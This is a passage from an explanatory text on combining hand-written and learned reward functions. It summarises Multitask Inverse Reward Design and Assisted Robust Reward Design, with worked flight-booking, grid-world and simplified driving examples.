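Another Bayesian approach centres a prior on the hand-written reward and updates it with evidence from human behaviour. The conflict between the two rewards reappears in the choice of prior, although this approach looks more principled than adding them. People usually write a reward because they want something to change, so the written reward will differ predictably from the preferences shown in their past behaviour. In toy simulations, the two approaches performed very similarly, and adding the rewards was slightly more robust. Adding also works when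 the two rewards measure different things, such as a clearance penalty and a learned imitation score.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, look for a method that produces a distribution over plausible rewards and becomes less certain when its sources conflict. A system could use this distribution to act, to ask questions, or to keep its options open until it has more information. The paper sets out four properties the distribution should have.

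The set of candidate rewards should include every reward that takes each of its weights from either the hand-written reward or the learned one. For example, the hand-written reward might weight clearance correctly but delay incorrectly, while the learned reward does the reverse. The true reward would then combine the hand-written weight for clearance with the learned weight for delay.

A good spread of rewards should also include intermediate trade-offs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books a flight for Alice. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours and $9 for one hour. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which favors the $9 option, but she has usually bought cheap ones, which favors the $1 option. The $2 flight is best if an hour of her time is worth between $0.25 and $1.33, and the $6 flight is best if it is worth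 between $1.33 and $3. A good spread covers all four choices, so the assistant has a reason to ask her. Adding the rewards from the two sources with equal weights selects the $2 flight and gives no sign of doubt.

The other two properties concern behaviour. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, the combined rewards should too. If they lead to different behaviours, each should appear about equally often, so that the reward with larger values does not automatically determine the outcome.

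To produce each reward in the spread, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) first draws a random proportion, such as 30%. It then simulates a set of trajectories, with 30% from a policy trained on one reward and the rest from a policy trained on the other. Finally, it uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole set. A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates trajectories from every term-by-term mixture of the two rewards.

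| Property | Adding rewards | Multiplying bell curves | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers term-by-term mixtures | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covers intermediate trade-offs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps behaviour the sources agree on | Partly | No | Yes | In fewer cases |
| Gives both behaviours similar weight | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that the average behaviour under any reward from MIRD is a mixture of the behaviours under the two original rewards, so its true return is never lower than that of the worse of those two behaviours. This guarantee is modest, since picking one of the two rewards at random also provides it, and it applies only in the environment used for the simulation.

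In the flight example, suppose MIRD simulates equal numbers of $1 and $9 bookings. A reward with one weight for price and one for time can explain why Alice chose both extremes and never the flights in between only if it gives higher scores to higher prices and longer flights. Each extreme then scores 10, while the other flights score 7 and 8. This reward reproduces the bookings, but on a new list it would rank a nine-hour flight for $9 above all four original flights.

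Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in a small grid world where a robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. No step can be reversed. The planner penalises actions that would prevent it from pursuing other plausible rewards later. In one test, the sources disagreed strongly about cake and toast, and both gave pasta a small reward. Adding the rewards made the robot produce cake or toast immediately. With MIRD it made dough and stopped, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. With MIRD-IF it kept the flour, in case both sources were wrong about cake and toast. Neither method is better in general, because guarding against more errors means learning less from what the sources agree on.

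In another test, one source rewarded toast with 1 point and the other rewarded cake with between 0.01 and 0.7 points. Adding the rewards always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to follow the larger reward, although they sometimes left the robot doing nothing.

Scaling MIRD up to driving would be difficult. The algorithm needs known dynamics, a list of all possible states and a reward that is a weighted sum of features, and every sample requires its own run of inverse reinforcement learning. In MIRD-IF, the number of mixtures also doubles with each reward term, so a nine-term reward like Gigaflow's would have 512. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave realistic environments to future work. They also suggest, but do not test, replacing one of the two rewards with a policy trained by imitation, which is the combination driving needs.

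### Asking the designers about new scenes

When a car reaches a double-parked van, there is no time to consult a person about which reward is right, but engineers can answer such questions during development. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) applies inverse reward design to this process in a simplified driving task. The car must merge into the leftmost lane among obstacles and other cars that keep a constant speed. Its reward is a weighted sum of six features, including speed, distance from other vehicles and control effort.

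The method estimates which other rewards are plausible given the designer's current reward and the scenes it was written for. It uses the likelihood from inverse reward design, with the true returns summed over all the scenes. It then searches for a new scene in which the designer's response would most reduce the uncertainty. The designer sees how the car drives there and revises the reward, which provides further evidence.

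He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards over four rounds. They compared the informative scenes with randomly chosen scenes and with scenes chosen for difficulty, where cars and obstacles were close by. They counted violations of seven criteria, such as colliding, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards designed with the informative scenes produced the fewest violations in new scenes.

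Some of the most useful scenes looked easy. On one road with only two other cars, the current reward made the car crash. In other scenes, the car narrowly avoided a collision and the experts rated its behaviour as poor, though it violated none of the seven criteria. An automatic search for violations would have missed these scenes. Crowded scenes were often less useful, probably because the experts had already dealt with that kind of difficulty in earlier rounds.

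This approach addresses a weakness of ordinary trial and error, in which designers correct only the faults they happen to see. It still depends on realistic scenes and on designers who can recognise bad driving. The experts could adjust only the hand-written reward, so the study did not test how to combine it with human demonstrations.

Computing time is another obstacle. In each round, the method plans a drive for every plausible reward in every candidate scene, so 1,000 rewards and 100 scenes would require 100,000 plans. This is feasible with the study's simple vehicle model, but He and Dragan say that training a new policy by reinforcement learning for each reward would be intractable. A policy that takes the reward weights as an input, as Gigaflow's does, might avoid the retraining.
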